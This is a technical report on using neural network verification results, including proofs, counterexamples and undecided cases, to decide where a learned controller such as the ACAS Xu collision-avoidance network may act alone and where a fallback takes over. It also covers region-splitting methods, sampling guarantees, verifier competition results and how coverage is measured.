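# Using Failed Proofs to Decide Where a Learned System May Act on Its Own

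## What a failed proof says, and how it can limit autonomy

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in a given region. The proof often succeeds for some inputs and fails for others. Engineers can use that split to limit autonomy by letting the network act alone where the proof succeeded and having a fallback (a lookup table, a simpler controller or a person) act everywhere else. Few systems set their boundary this way, and most of those are experiments. The most studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

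### The network and the table it would replace

A neural network computes its output in layers. In the networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied, each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result on if it is positive. If the result is negative, the node passes on zero. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and a whole layer computes

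$$V_i = \text{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i), \qquad \text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x),$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights and $B_i$ the constants. Training sets these numbers. Nobody can read the network's behaviour off them, but once training ends the network is a fixed mathematical function, so it is at least possible to prove things about it.

Before ACAS Xu was a network, its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with uncertain outcomes, and computed in advance how good each possible response would be. The system has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Its output is one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the drone can carry on. The other four are weak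 turns left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong turns left or right, at 3 degrees per second.

The scores are stored in a very large table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports 120 million grid points with five scores each. These 600 million numbers take up over 2 gigabytes, even after engineers reduced the original table by a factor of 180. Pagetti (2023) gives the table's size as 4 gigabytes. Certified aircraft computers are old and have little memory by comparison, and Julian and colleagues estimated that a replacement for the table would have to fit in roughly 120 megabytes.

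Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the five remaining inputs and has 300 ReLU nodes, and together they need less than 3 megabytes.

The networks imitate the table unevenly, though. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the table, point by point. The networks agreed with the table at 92 to 99% of the points where it gives "clear of conflict", but at only 57 to 70% of the points where it orders a turn. Because "clear of conflict" covers most of the table, an overall average would be high and would hide the errors that matter most.

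### Three results, and what each one means

A verifier needs the rule in exact form. This is the property. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it with a precondition $P$, which picks out the inputs of interest, and a condition $Q$, which describes the forbidden output. For a network $N$, the verifier searches for an input $x$ such that

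$$P(x) \wedge Q(N(x)).$$

For ACAS Xu, $P$ might be "the intruder is directly ahead" and $Q$ "the network advises clear of conflict". If no such $x$ exists, the property holds. (Verifiers report this as UNSAT, for "unsatisfiable", and a violation as SAT, so SAT is the bad news.)

A tiny network shows how such a proof differs from a test. The network has one input $x$, two hidden nodes, and the output $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$. Suppose we want to show that the output always equals the input. Testing a million values would turn up no exception, but it wouldn't prove that the property holds for the values we didn't test. A proof has to cover only two cases. If $x$ is positive or zero, the second term is zero and the output is $x$. If $x$ is negative, the first term is zero and the output is $-(-x)$, which is $x$. But each additional ReLU node can double the number of cases, so a network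 with 300 nodes can have up to $2^{300}$. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly.

A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (a specific input on which the network violates the property), or neither. The third result commonly occurs when the program runs out of time or uses a method that is too imprecise. Some fast methods enclose the network's possible outputs in a larger, simpler set. If that set overlaps the forbidden outputs, the method cannot determine whether the network can produce a forbidden output or the enclosure is just too loose.

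In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give a tool 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for a timeout or an "unknown". A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

An undecided result depends on the tool and the time limit as well as on the network. The competition includes 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. On one, the tool PyRAT finished a proof in 1.84 seconds, while another, NNV, returned no answer. Larger networks are harder for every tool. On a set of six image classifiers, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, left 2,994 of 60,000 problems undecided after 1,000 seconds each. For one of those networks, it left 14% undecided.

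Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers counted 94 answers from fourth-placed NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. A false proof is the more serious kind of mistake for a scheme that gives the network freedom wherever a proof exists.

### Reluplex, 2017

The first substantial proofs about the ACAS Xu networks came from Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, so that it can handle ReLU nodes directly and split into cases only when it has to. They checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most or all of the 45. In total they ran 171 checks, which yielded 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. Five of the properties show the whole range:

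| Property | Networks | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the penalty score for clear of conflict stays under a fixed limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, clear of conflict never gets the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the network never advises clear of conflict (first of two versions) | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
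| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the network advises clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing in total. The fastest tools of 2026 need around two seconds for many problems from the same set, so Reluplex's timeouts are out of date. All three results still occur, sometimes for one property across near-identical networks.

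Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex without a plan for what should happen in flight on the inputs that failed. They expected to address the counterexample in the last row by retraining the network.

### Why "not proved" is wider than "unsafe"

A counterexample shows that at least one input in the region breaks the property. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) stresses that a counterexample does not show how many other inputs do. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise argues that a SAT result alone gives engineers little information about how prone a network is to fail. Showing that the whole region is bad requires a separate proof that no input in it obeys the property. If neither this proof nor the original one succeeds, the verifier can split the region into smaller pieces and try again.

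Suppose engineers divide the inputs into 1,000 boxes of equal size. The verifier proves the property on 900, finds a counterexample in 60 and cannot decide the other 40. The uncertified region is then 10% of the input space. The share that violates the property could be anything from almost nothing to the full 10%, because the verifier has shown only that each of the 60 boxes contains at least one bad input. The uncertified region includes inputs known to fail, inputs the verifier could not decide, and good inputs that share a box with a bad one.

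A network can also violate a property without being dangerous. In the second row of the table, 35 of 36 networks violate the property, but Katz and colleagues later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The property was stricter than safety required. A property can also be too weak, so that a region counts as certified even though the network does something harmful there that nobody thought to forbid.

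### The scheme

Put in order, the method has six steps.

1. Engineers state the property and the range of inputs over which it must hold.
2. They divide that range into regions, usually boxes with an interval for each input. (Some algorithms choose the cuts themselves.)
3. They run the verifier on each region and certify the ones for which it returns a proof.
4. They store the remaining regions in a form that the onboard computer can search quickly.
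5. At run time a monitor checks which kind of region the current input falls in.
6. If the region is certified, the network acts. If not, the fallback does.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposed a hybrid design of this kind for ACAS Xu. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. For each box, a verifier checks whether every advisory the network could give there is consistent with the table. Boxes without a proof go into a "safety net", together with their table entries. In operation, a check module searches the safety net first and uses the network only if the current situation is not there.

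In symbols, with $C$ for the certified region, $U$ for everything else and $F$ for the fallback, the system's action is

$$A(x) = \begin{cases} N(x) & \text{if } x \in C \\ F(x) & \text{if } x \in U. \end{cases}$$

If $F$ satisfies the property throughout $U$, the combined system satisfies it on every input in the range. This assumes that the verifier's proofs are sound and that the monitor places each input in the right region. The guarantee also covers only individual decisions, and a series of individually correct decisions may not keep two aircraft apart.

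The scheme is attractive because a failed proof does not make the system less safe, provided that the fallback is sound. If a weak verifier fails to prove that a safe region is safe, the fallback runs there unnecessarily, which uses extra memory, computing time or somebody's attention. A poor network also increases reliance on the fallback without making the system less safe. Christensen and colleagues point out that even the worst network can be made safe if the lookup table beside it is large enough. With a table that large, however, the network no longer saves much.

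### What a fallback needs

Everything above leans on $F$, and the three kinds of fallback make quite different demands.

A lookup table needs memory and a trusted source for its entries. ACAS Xu is unusual in having such a source, because its table existed before the neural network. The table serves as the specification, so its answers are correct by definition. A robot that learned to navigate by trial and error has no such reference.

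A backup controller computes a safe action when the situation arises. Corsi and colleagues use a shield, a component that checks the network's proposed action and replaces it if it would break the property. Engineers need a formal specification to build the shield from, at least one safe action in every state where it might have to intervene, and enough computing power to find that action before the next decision is due. A safe stop is a simpler, related option that works much better for a ground robot than for an aircraft.

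A person taking over a situation needs warning, time, and enough information to understand it. A design can name the pilot as the fallback without providing any of these. In Christensen and colleagues' concept of operations, the pilot must instead judge whether each advisory is safe to fly before following it, whether it comes from the network or the table. The pilot is therefore a check on the whole system rather than the fallback for its uncertified part.

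### Two policies that resemble this one

A stricter policy would be to refuse deployment after any failed proof. This is simple and probably right where no trustworthy fallback exists, but applied generally it would leave very little to deploy. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks and picked the five best for each. In one task, a simple two-dimensional world, none of the five collided with anything in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. None of the hundreds of trained models they analysed was safe over its whole input range. They object that when verification is used alone, practitioners have no alternative action and no clear next step after a verdict of "unsafe".

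The other policy is to hand over control whenever the network's confidence score is low. At run time the two policies can look the same, since in both a monitor selects the network or the fallback from moment to moment. But a confidence score is itself an output of the trained network, and ordinary training does not ensure that it drops wherever the network is wrong. An ACAS Xu network could score a wrong turn far above the right one, which would look like high confidence. A boundary based on proof does not depend on these scores. Engineers fix it before deployment, and an input in the uncertified region goes to the fallback even if the network scores one action far above the rest. Confidence scores have the practical advantage of requiring no formal property and no division of the input space, so engineers can use them on inputs such as camera images, where both are hard to produce.

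## How the input space is divided into proved and unproved parts

Most methods for finding the certified region start with one box that covers the whole input range. They cut it into smaller and smaller boxes, stopping on each box once the verifier proves it or it is too small to be worth cutting again. The fallback handles inputs in the unproved boxes, so a better way of cutting lets the network act on its own over more of the input range.

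### Splitting, step by step

Suppose the property has the form "the output is at least 0". Engineers can put many properties into this form by adding a layer to the network. For example, if one score must stay below another, the extra layer subtracts the first from the second.

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the output over the whole box.
2. If the lower bound is at least 0, certify the box.
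3. If the upper bound is below 0, every input in the box breaks the property. Mark the box as unsafe and stop cutting it.
4. Otherwise cut the box in half along one input and return to step 1 with each half.
5. When a box reaches a minimum size, stop and leave it uncertified.

Suppose a function has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the output $x_1 - x_2 + 0.25$, and the procedure certifies a box when the output's lower bound there is at least 0. The output is lowest where $x_1$ is smallest and $x_2$ is largest, so the lower bound over the whole unit square is $0 - 1 + 0.25 = -0.75$, and the procedure can't certify the square as a whole. Cutting each input's range in half gives four boxes of side 1/2. The procedure certifies the box where $x_1$ is at least 1/2 and $x_2$ is at most 1/2, because the lower bound there is $0.5 - 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25$. The other three boxes have lower bounds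 of −0.25, −0.25 and −0.75, so 25% of the square is certified. With boxes of side 1/4, the procedure certifies 10 of 16, or 62.5% of the square, and with boxes of side 1/8 it certifies 43 of 64, or 67.2%.

The truly safe inputs make up 71.9% of the square and lie below the line $x_2 = x_1 + 0.25$. Because the line is diagonal, the edges of the boxes can't match it exactly. At side 1/8 the line cuts through six boxes, each of them half safe. The procedure can't certify any of the six, so it gives up three boxes' worth of safe inputs, or 4.7% of the square. Halving the side again halves this loss but doubles the number of boxes along the line. With more inputs, the number of boxes along the boundary grows much faster. Each halving multiplies it by roughly 16 for five inputs and by about two million for 22.

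In this example the bound on each box is exact, so the whole loss comes from the shape and size of the boxes. Real networks add another loss, because the bounds themselves are loose. To see this, write the same function as a small network with two hidden nodes, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(2x_2)$, and let the output be the first minus the second plus 0.25. On the unit square this is still $x_1 - x_2 + 0.25$. But a simple verifier bounds each node separately and then combines the results. It takes $x_2$ at its lowest in one node and at its highest in the other, which no actual input does. The bound is too pessimistic, and the certified region shrinks:

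| Side of each box | Number of boxes | Certified, exact bound | Certified, loose bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 25.0% | 0% |
| 1/4 | 16 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 1/8 | 64 | 67.2% | 56.3% |
| 1/16 | 256 | 69.5% | 64.5% |

Smaller boxes reduce both losses, so a verifier with crude bounds can still get close to 71.9% if it can afford enough boxes.

### Over-approximation, exact solvers and samples

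The loose bound above is an over-approximation, meaning that it encloses every output the network can produce and some it can't. A tighter method, called linear relaxation, expresses each node as a linear function of the inputs where it can. In the small network, neither hidden node receives a negative value, so the method can treat both as plain sums. The surplus $x_2$ terms then cancel and the bound is exact.

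Trouble starts when a node's incoming value $z$ can have either sign. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the ReLU has a bend in the middle of its range, and the method encloses it between two straight lines. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, give them as

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l},$$

where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1, and the verifier picks the one that gives the best result. For $z$ between −1 and 1, the upper line passes through 0.5 at $z = 0$, where the true value is 0. If a cut narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5, that gap shrinks to 0.25. If a cut leaves $z$ with only one sign, the gap disappears. This is why splitting improves the bounds as well as the fit of the boxes.

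An over-approximating verifier can fail to certify a safe box but, bugs and rounding aside, it never certifies an unsafe one. Given enough time, an exact solver either proves a box safe or finds a counterexample in it, so the only boxes it leaves uncertified are those that contain a violation. The strongest tools compute fast bounds first, then split the problem into cases if the bounds are inconclusive.

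However, "exact" usually refers to real-number arithmetic, and computers round. Ladner and colleagues note that whether a point very close to the edge of a property counts as a counterexample can depend on how a computer runs the network. In the 2026 competition, they therefore re-ran every submitted counterexample on one fixed software setup. Rounding also matters for proofs, because the network on board may not behave exactly like the network in the proof.

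In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) avoid this problem by adding a layer to the network that rounds every input to the nearest point on a fixed grid. The network can then receive only finitely many inputs, so engineers can test them all on the actual hardware and classify every grid cell as safe or unsafe. For a version of the ACAS Xu problem, the grid had 860,672 points, and running the larger of two networks on all of them took 0.87 seconds. The verifier ReluVal needed 171 seconds to check a single property of that network.

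The rounded network behaves differently between grid points, but Jia and Rinard argue that the difference is acceptable because earlier simulations of the lookup table with nearest-point rounding gave effective advisories. The number of inputs is a harder limit, since ten values for each of 22 inputs would make $10^{22}$ points.

A third way to judge a box is sampling. The verifier runs the network on random points in the box and treats the range of those outputs as the full range. The true range is never narrower and may be wider, so the verifier can mistake an unsafe box for a safe one. Ladner and colleagues include one such tool, SobolBox, whose developer describes its "safe" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

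### Why the exact answer is expensive

Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a single box contains a violation is NP-complete. Anyone can check a counterexample quickly by running the network once, but finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the problem is to choose true or false for each of a set of variables so that a long list of three-part conditions all hold.

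One benchmark in the 2026 competition translated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables each, into networks with a single hidden layer, so that a verifier could settle the property only by solving the formula. Four tools solved all 100, even though 3-SAT is NP-complete. NP-completeness concerns the worst case as problems grow, and many individual problems are manageable.

Dividing up the input space requires more than a yes-or-no answer. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* gives an exact method for counting the inputs that violate a property. The algorithm uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a box contains a violation and, if so, whether it also contains a safe input. If the box contains both, the algorithm halves it and checks each half in the same way. At the end, every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On a two-input network with a grid of 10,201 points, this method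 found 8,951 violations (87.7%).

The counting problem is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist, and at least as hard as anything in NP. Every node of the cutting tree already requires solving an NP-complete problem. The same paper therefore presents CountingProVe, a randomised method that needs less computation. It repeatedly cuts the space at the median of some sampled violations and keeps one half at random. Once the remaining space is small enough, it counts the violations there exactly and scales the count back up. This gives a probabilistic lower bound on the violation rate but does not show where the violations are.

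A monitor needs to know where the safe regions are. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) call the task of listing all of them AllDNN-Verification. It is #P-hard, because adding up the sizes of the regions in a complete list would solve the counting problem. They also note that no fast deterministic algorithm can even approximate the total size to within a constant factor, unless P equals NP.

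### Sampling with a guarantee: ε-ProVe

Marzari and colleagues address this hardness with an algorithm called ε-ProVe, which follows the splitting procedure above but replaces the proof in step 1 with sampling. For each box, it draws $n$ random points and runs the network on them. It returns the box as safe if all the outputs are at least 0 and as unsafe if all are below 0. If the outputs are mixed, it splits the box, down to a minimum side length of $\varepsilon$.

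The guarantee rests on a statistical result that Samuel Wilks published in 1942. Rank all the points in a box by the network's output, and consider the worst share, $1 - R$, of them. One random point misses this worst share with probability $R$, and $n$ independent points all miss it with probability $R^n$. So with probability

$$\alpha = 1 - R^n$$

at least one sample lands in the worst share. If even that sample has an output of at least 0, so does every point ranked above it, and those points make up at least a share $R$ of the box. The argument doesn't require any knowledge of the network's internals.

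Marzari and colleagues used $R = 99.5\%$ and $n = 3{,}500$. For a single box, $R^n$ is then about 1 in 40 million. A run returns many boxes, and the chance that something goes wrong in at least one of them is larger. To keep the overall confidence at $\alpha$ across $m$ boxes, the algorithm needs

$$n \ge \log_R\!\left(1 - \alpha^{1/m}\right)$$

samples in each. For 99.9% overall confidence and up to 10,000 boxes, 3,250 samples are enough.

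Their Theorem 4 gives two guarantees, which hold together with probability at least $\alpha$. The safety guarantee is that at most a share $1 - R$ of each returned box is unsafe. The coverage guarantee is that the returned boxes fill at least

$$\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^d$$

of the truly safe region. Here $d$ is the number of inputs, and $k$ describes how chunky the safe region is: it must be possible to divide it into boxes whose sides are all at least $k\varepsilon$ long. The factor comes from lining up such boxes with a grid of spacing $\varepsilon$. A box $k$ cells wide can lose up to one cell at each end, which leaves $k - 2$ of them, and the same loss occurs along every input.

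The factor falls quickly as inputs are added:

| Inputs ($d$) | Guaranteed share, $k = 10$ | Guaranteed share, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 22 | 0.007 | 0.64 |

A larger $k$ helps, but it requires a finer grid because the safe boxes have to fit inside the unit cube. With $k = 10$, the spacing $\varepsilon$ can be at most 0.1. The theorem also requires $R > 1 - \varepsilon^d$, so a finer grid needs an $R$ closer to 1 and therefore more samples. For five inputs and 1,000 boxes, 99.9% confidence then takes about 1.4 million samples per box. For 22 inputs, it takes about $10^{23}$, which is infeasible.

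At least one published experiment doesn't meet this condition. With $R = 99.5\%$, the theorem requires every box to fill at least 0.5% of the input space. ε-ProVe returned 335 boxes that together filled 78.5% of a square, an average of 0.23% each, so many were smaller than the theorem allows. The safety guarantee still applies to this run, but the coverage guarantee doesn't, so its high coverage is an experimental finding.

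The experimental coverage is very good:

| Network | Inputs | Returned as safe | Reference value | Time, ε-ProVe | Time, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 s | 234 min |
| Another small test network | 2 | 43.69% | 44.46% (exact) | 0.3 s | 196 min |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 64.72% | 67.59% (a million samples) | 60.6 s | 0.6 s |
| One ACAS Xu network | 5 | 97.47% | 99.25% (a million samples) | 26.9 s | 0.6 s |

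On the robot network, the method found about 96% of the safe region, although the worst-case factor for 22 inputs would have allowed it to find almost none. The million-sample estimates are even faster, but they give only a percentage and no boxes that a monitor could search.

How a box is cut greatly affects the number of boxes and the running time. Marzari and colleagues tried five rules. On the ACAS Xu network, choosing at random which input to cut produced 22,853 boxes in 4 minutes 20 seconds, while choosing the cut to separate safe samples from unsafe ones as cleanly as possible produced 2,462 boxes in 26.9 seconds. Having fewer boxes also makes the onboard computer's table smaller, and some schemes cluster boxes afterwards for the same reason.

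The ACAS Xu runs also show how large the violations are, which Katz and colleagues' counterexamples could not. For the rule that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score, Marzari and colleagues estimated from samples that violations occupy between 0.15% and 2.8% of the rule's input range, across 32 networks that break it. If a verifier could find the boundary exactly, each network could keep control over at least 97% of that range by volume.

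A box certified by sampling can still contain unsafe inputs. Marzari and colleagues used an exact method to check the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had returned as safe for one of the two-input networks. Two of them contained unsafe inputs, which made up 0.031% of one box and 0.049% of the other. Both shares are far below the 0.5% that the guarantee permits. (The paper gives the permitted share as 0.05%, but $1 - R$ is 0.5%.) A monitor using these boxes would nevertheless let the network act on some inputs where it breaks the rule.

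The guarantee concerns points drawn evenly from the box, but some systems could spend much of their time in an unsafe part of it. One remedy is to use sampling to propose the boxes and a formal verifier to check them. Marzari and colleagues did this on a small scale, using the verifier VeriNet to confirm the result for two networks whose entire input range ε-ProVe had declared safe.

### Regions that are not boxes

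The certified region does not have to consist of boxes cut from a grid. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, built regions from data instead. They took about 2.7 million ACAS Xu inputs with known correct advisories and grouped neighbouring inputs that shared an advisory. For each group, they used Reluplex to try to prove that the network gives that advisory everywhere within a certain distance of the group's centre.

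This yielded 177 proved regions. The network always gives the right advisory in 125 of them, while the proofs for the other 52 rule out only particular wrong advisories. Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed run-time guards that would detect inputs outside the proved conditions and trigger a fail-safe action, an early version of the approach this report describes. Starting from data keeps each proof small, and the proofs can run in parallel. But it leaves gaps between the regions, and the number of regions doesn't show how much of the input space they fill.

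Preimage approximation is a more systematic alternative. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that the network maps to those outputs, so the preimage of "output at least 0" is the safe region. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks because a ReLU network is linear on each part of the input space where the same nodes are switched on, and the number of such parts can grow exponentially with the number of nodes.

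PREMAP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, computes an approximation from the inside. It uses linear relaxation to find a linear function of the inputs that is always at or below the network's output:

$$\underline{A}x + \underline{b} \;\le\; f(x).$$

The output must be at least 0 wherever the left-hand side is. A box method uses such a bound only to accept or reject a whole box. PREMAP keeps the part of the box where the bound is at least 0. This part is a polytope, a shape whose flat sides can be at any angle. In the worked example, the bound is exactly $x_1 - x_2 + 0.25$, so PREMAP would certify the whole safe region, which is 71.9% of the input space, without any cuts.

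The safe region of a real network has a curved boundary, which one flat cut can't match. PREMAP therefore splits the input region, finds a new bound for each part and collects the resulting polytopes. It can stop at any time and still give a valid answer. Random samples help it choose where to split and how to tilt each bound, but the proof that a polytope is safe doesn't depend on them. This is the important difference from ε-ProVe, which uses samples as its evidence. Zhang and colleagues also compute outer approximations, which contain the whole safe region and possibly some unsafe inputs. These can show that a network is safe on too little of its range, but a monitor can't rely on them to decide when to give the network control.

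PREMAP can also split on a hidden node, treating the cases where its incoming value is positive and negative separately. This removes that node's relaxation error and scales better to many inputs than splitting on the inputs does. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) extended the method to convolutional networks, the standard design for images. Their version, PREMAP2, ran at least ten times faster on control tasks. On images with a patch that an attacker can fill with any pattern, it finished three times as many non-trivial cases within the time limit.

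A monitor would need more computation to check these better shapes. Checking a box takes two comparisons per input, while checking each flat side of a polytope takes a weighted sum over all the inputs. If the regions come from splitting on hidden nodes, their edges depend on those nodes, so the monitor would also have to read the nodes' values as the network runs.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

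In the 2026 competition the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems. Results elsewhere were mixed:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Region in each problem | Best undisputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | Wide ranges of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
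| Safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | The whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| VGG16 image classifier | about 150,000 | 138 million | Pixel changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 9,408 | 3.6 million | Pixel changes to one image | 178 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | Pixel changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binary network | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Pixel changes to one image | 36 of 45, no proofs |

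A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but verifiers proved every VGG16 property and struggled with the transformers, whose internal operations are harder to enclose between straight lines. Training also matters, though the winning verifier still failed on 22 of 60 problems involving six image classifiers that developers had trained to resist small input changes. The organisers had deliberately included many hard problems.

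On the transformer benchmark, ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. The organisers don't know the true answers in advance, and they treat a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The benchmark's designers had already removed the cases where a standard attack found a counterexample, so a false proof could easily pass unnoticed. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose requiring each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

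The column describing the region matters most for dividing up an input space. For the vision transformers, a typical problem lets every pixel of one small photograph vary by 1/255 of its range. A successful proof covers a 3,072-dimensional box with sides less than a hundredth of the range, which is less than one part in $10^{6000}$ of all possible images. No collection of such boxes could cover a useful share of the space. Almost all proofs over wide ranges are for networks with a handful of inputs, such as ACAS Xu and the small controllers. Even for these networks, the proved share of the volume doesn't measure what share of the situations the system will meet is covered.

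## How coverage is measured, and what the number leaves out

Coverage is the certified share of some total, and the choice of total can matter more than the quality of the verifier. For example, a verifier might certify a warehouse robot's network everywhere except around a loading dock. The dock makes up 1% of the input space by volume but holds 20% of the grid points, because engineers laid a finer grid there. The robot spends 40% of its time at the dock, where pallets arrive. People also walk through the dock, so a wrong move there does ten times as much harm on average as one elsewhere.

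| Measure | Coverage | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of volume | 99% | How much of the possible input range has the verifier settled? |
| Share of grid points | 80% | How much of a fallback table could engineers delete? |
| Share of situations met in use | 60% | How often will the network act alone? |
| Share weighted by harm | 13% | How much of the potential harm lies where the network is certified? |

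For the last figure, the certified part contributes $0.6 \times 1$ and the dock $0.4 \times 10$, so the share is $0.6/4.6$. Apart from the grid count, the measures are all versions of one formula,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\int_C w(x)\,dx}{\int_X w(x)\,dx},$$

where $X$ is the whole input space and $C$ the certified region. For volume, the weight $w$ is 1 everywhere. For use, it is the probability of meeting $x$, and for harm it is that probability times the damage a wrong action would do.

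Volume is the easiest measure to report because it requires no knowledge of how anyone will use the system. But it depends on where engineers set the limits of each input. If 80% of a range is certified and they double the range by adding distances at which nothing can go wrong, coverage rises to 90% even though the network hasn't changed.

The harm weight is the hardest to obtain. Car makers already use something like it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 rates hazardous events by severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure corresponds to the probability of meeting a situation, and severity to the damage. Rating severity requires knowing what kind of mistake occurred. In the paper's example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions with two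 false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" would look the same if all four had been missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### The operational profile

Coverage by use requires an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the situations a system meets in operation. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives this definition and warns that testing on a different mix of situations can bias the result.

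*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the bias with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94% accuracy, and a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by reweighting their results to match that ratio.

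Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, do the same reweighting over small cells of the input space. If $\lambda_i$ is the probability of a mistake in cell $i$ and $Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls there, the overall probability of a mistake is

$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i.$$

If $\lambda_i$ is set to 0 in certified cells and 1 in all others, the same sum gives the share of situations in which the fallback takes over. To estimate $Op_i$, Zhao and colleagues add up smooth bumps placed on every recorded data point. Their two-input example has 62,500 cells, and five inputs at the same resolution would need about a trillion. The method also assumes that the data come from real use. Zhao and colleagues concede that this may not hold, because developers usually collect training data with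 similar numbers of examples from each category.

Coarser categories are easier to manage. *CUBICS* (2026) keeps a separate failure rate for each of eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, then weights each rate by how often that combination occurs. When the weather changes, engineers can update the weights and keep the failure rates.

Coverage is easier to measure when a system has a monitor that already decides at each step whether the network or the shield acts. Engineers can run the system in simulation or trials and count the steps on which the network acts alone. The share of such steps is called coverage by use, and the remaining share is the shield's activation rate. Because consecutive steps are very similar, 10,000 steps from one trip are much weaker evidence than 10,000 steps from different trips.

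### What volume implies about use

Volume does limit the activation rate if we know something about where the system goes. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) derives such limits for FEARL, a robot controller in which a large model interprets images and instructions and a small, verifiable network picks the action.

Let the whole input space have volume 1, and let $\mu(R)$ be the volume of a region $R$. The visit density $d(x)$ describes where the system spends its time, so that the share of steps spent in $R$ is the integral of $d$ over $R$. A system that visited everything equally would have $d = 1$ everywhere. Write $\bar d$ for the highest density anywhere and $U$ for the uncertified region. The activation rate is then

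$$\alpha = \int_U d(x)\,dx \;\le\; \bar d\,\mu(U),$$

because replacing $d$ with its maximum can only make the integral larger.

The limit on violations works in the same way. Assume that the shield always finds a safe action in $U$. Violations can then come only from inputs that the verifier certified by mistake. FEARL's certificates come from an extended version of ε-ProVe, the sampling method, which allows a share $\rho$ of the certified volume to be unsafe. If $V$ is the set of inputs on which the network breaks a rule, the violation rate is

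$$\beta = \int_{C \cap V} d(x)\,dx \;\le\; \bar d\,\mu(C \cap V) \;\le\; \bar d\,\rho\,\mu(C).$$

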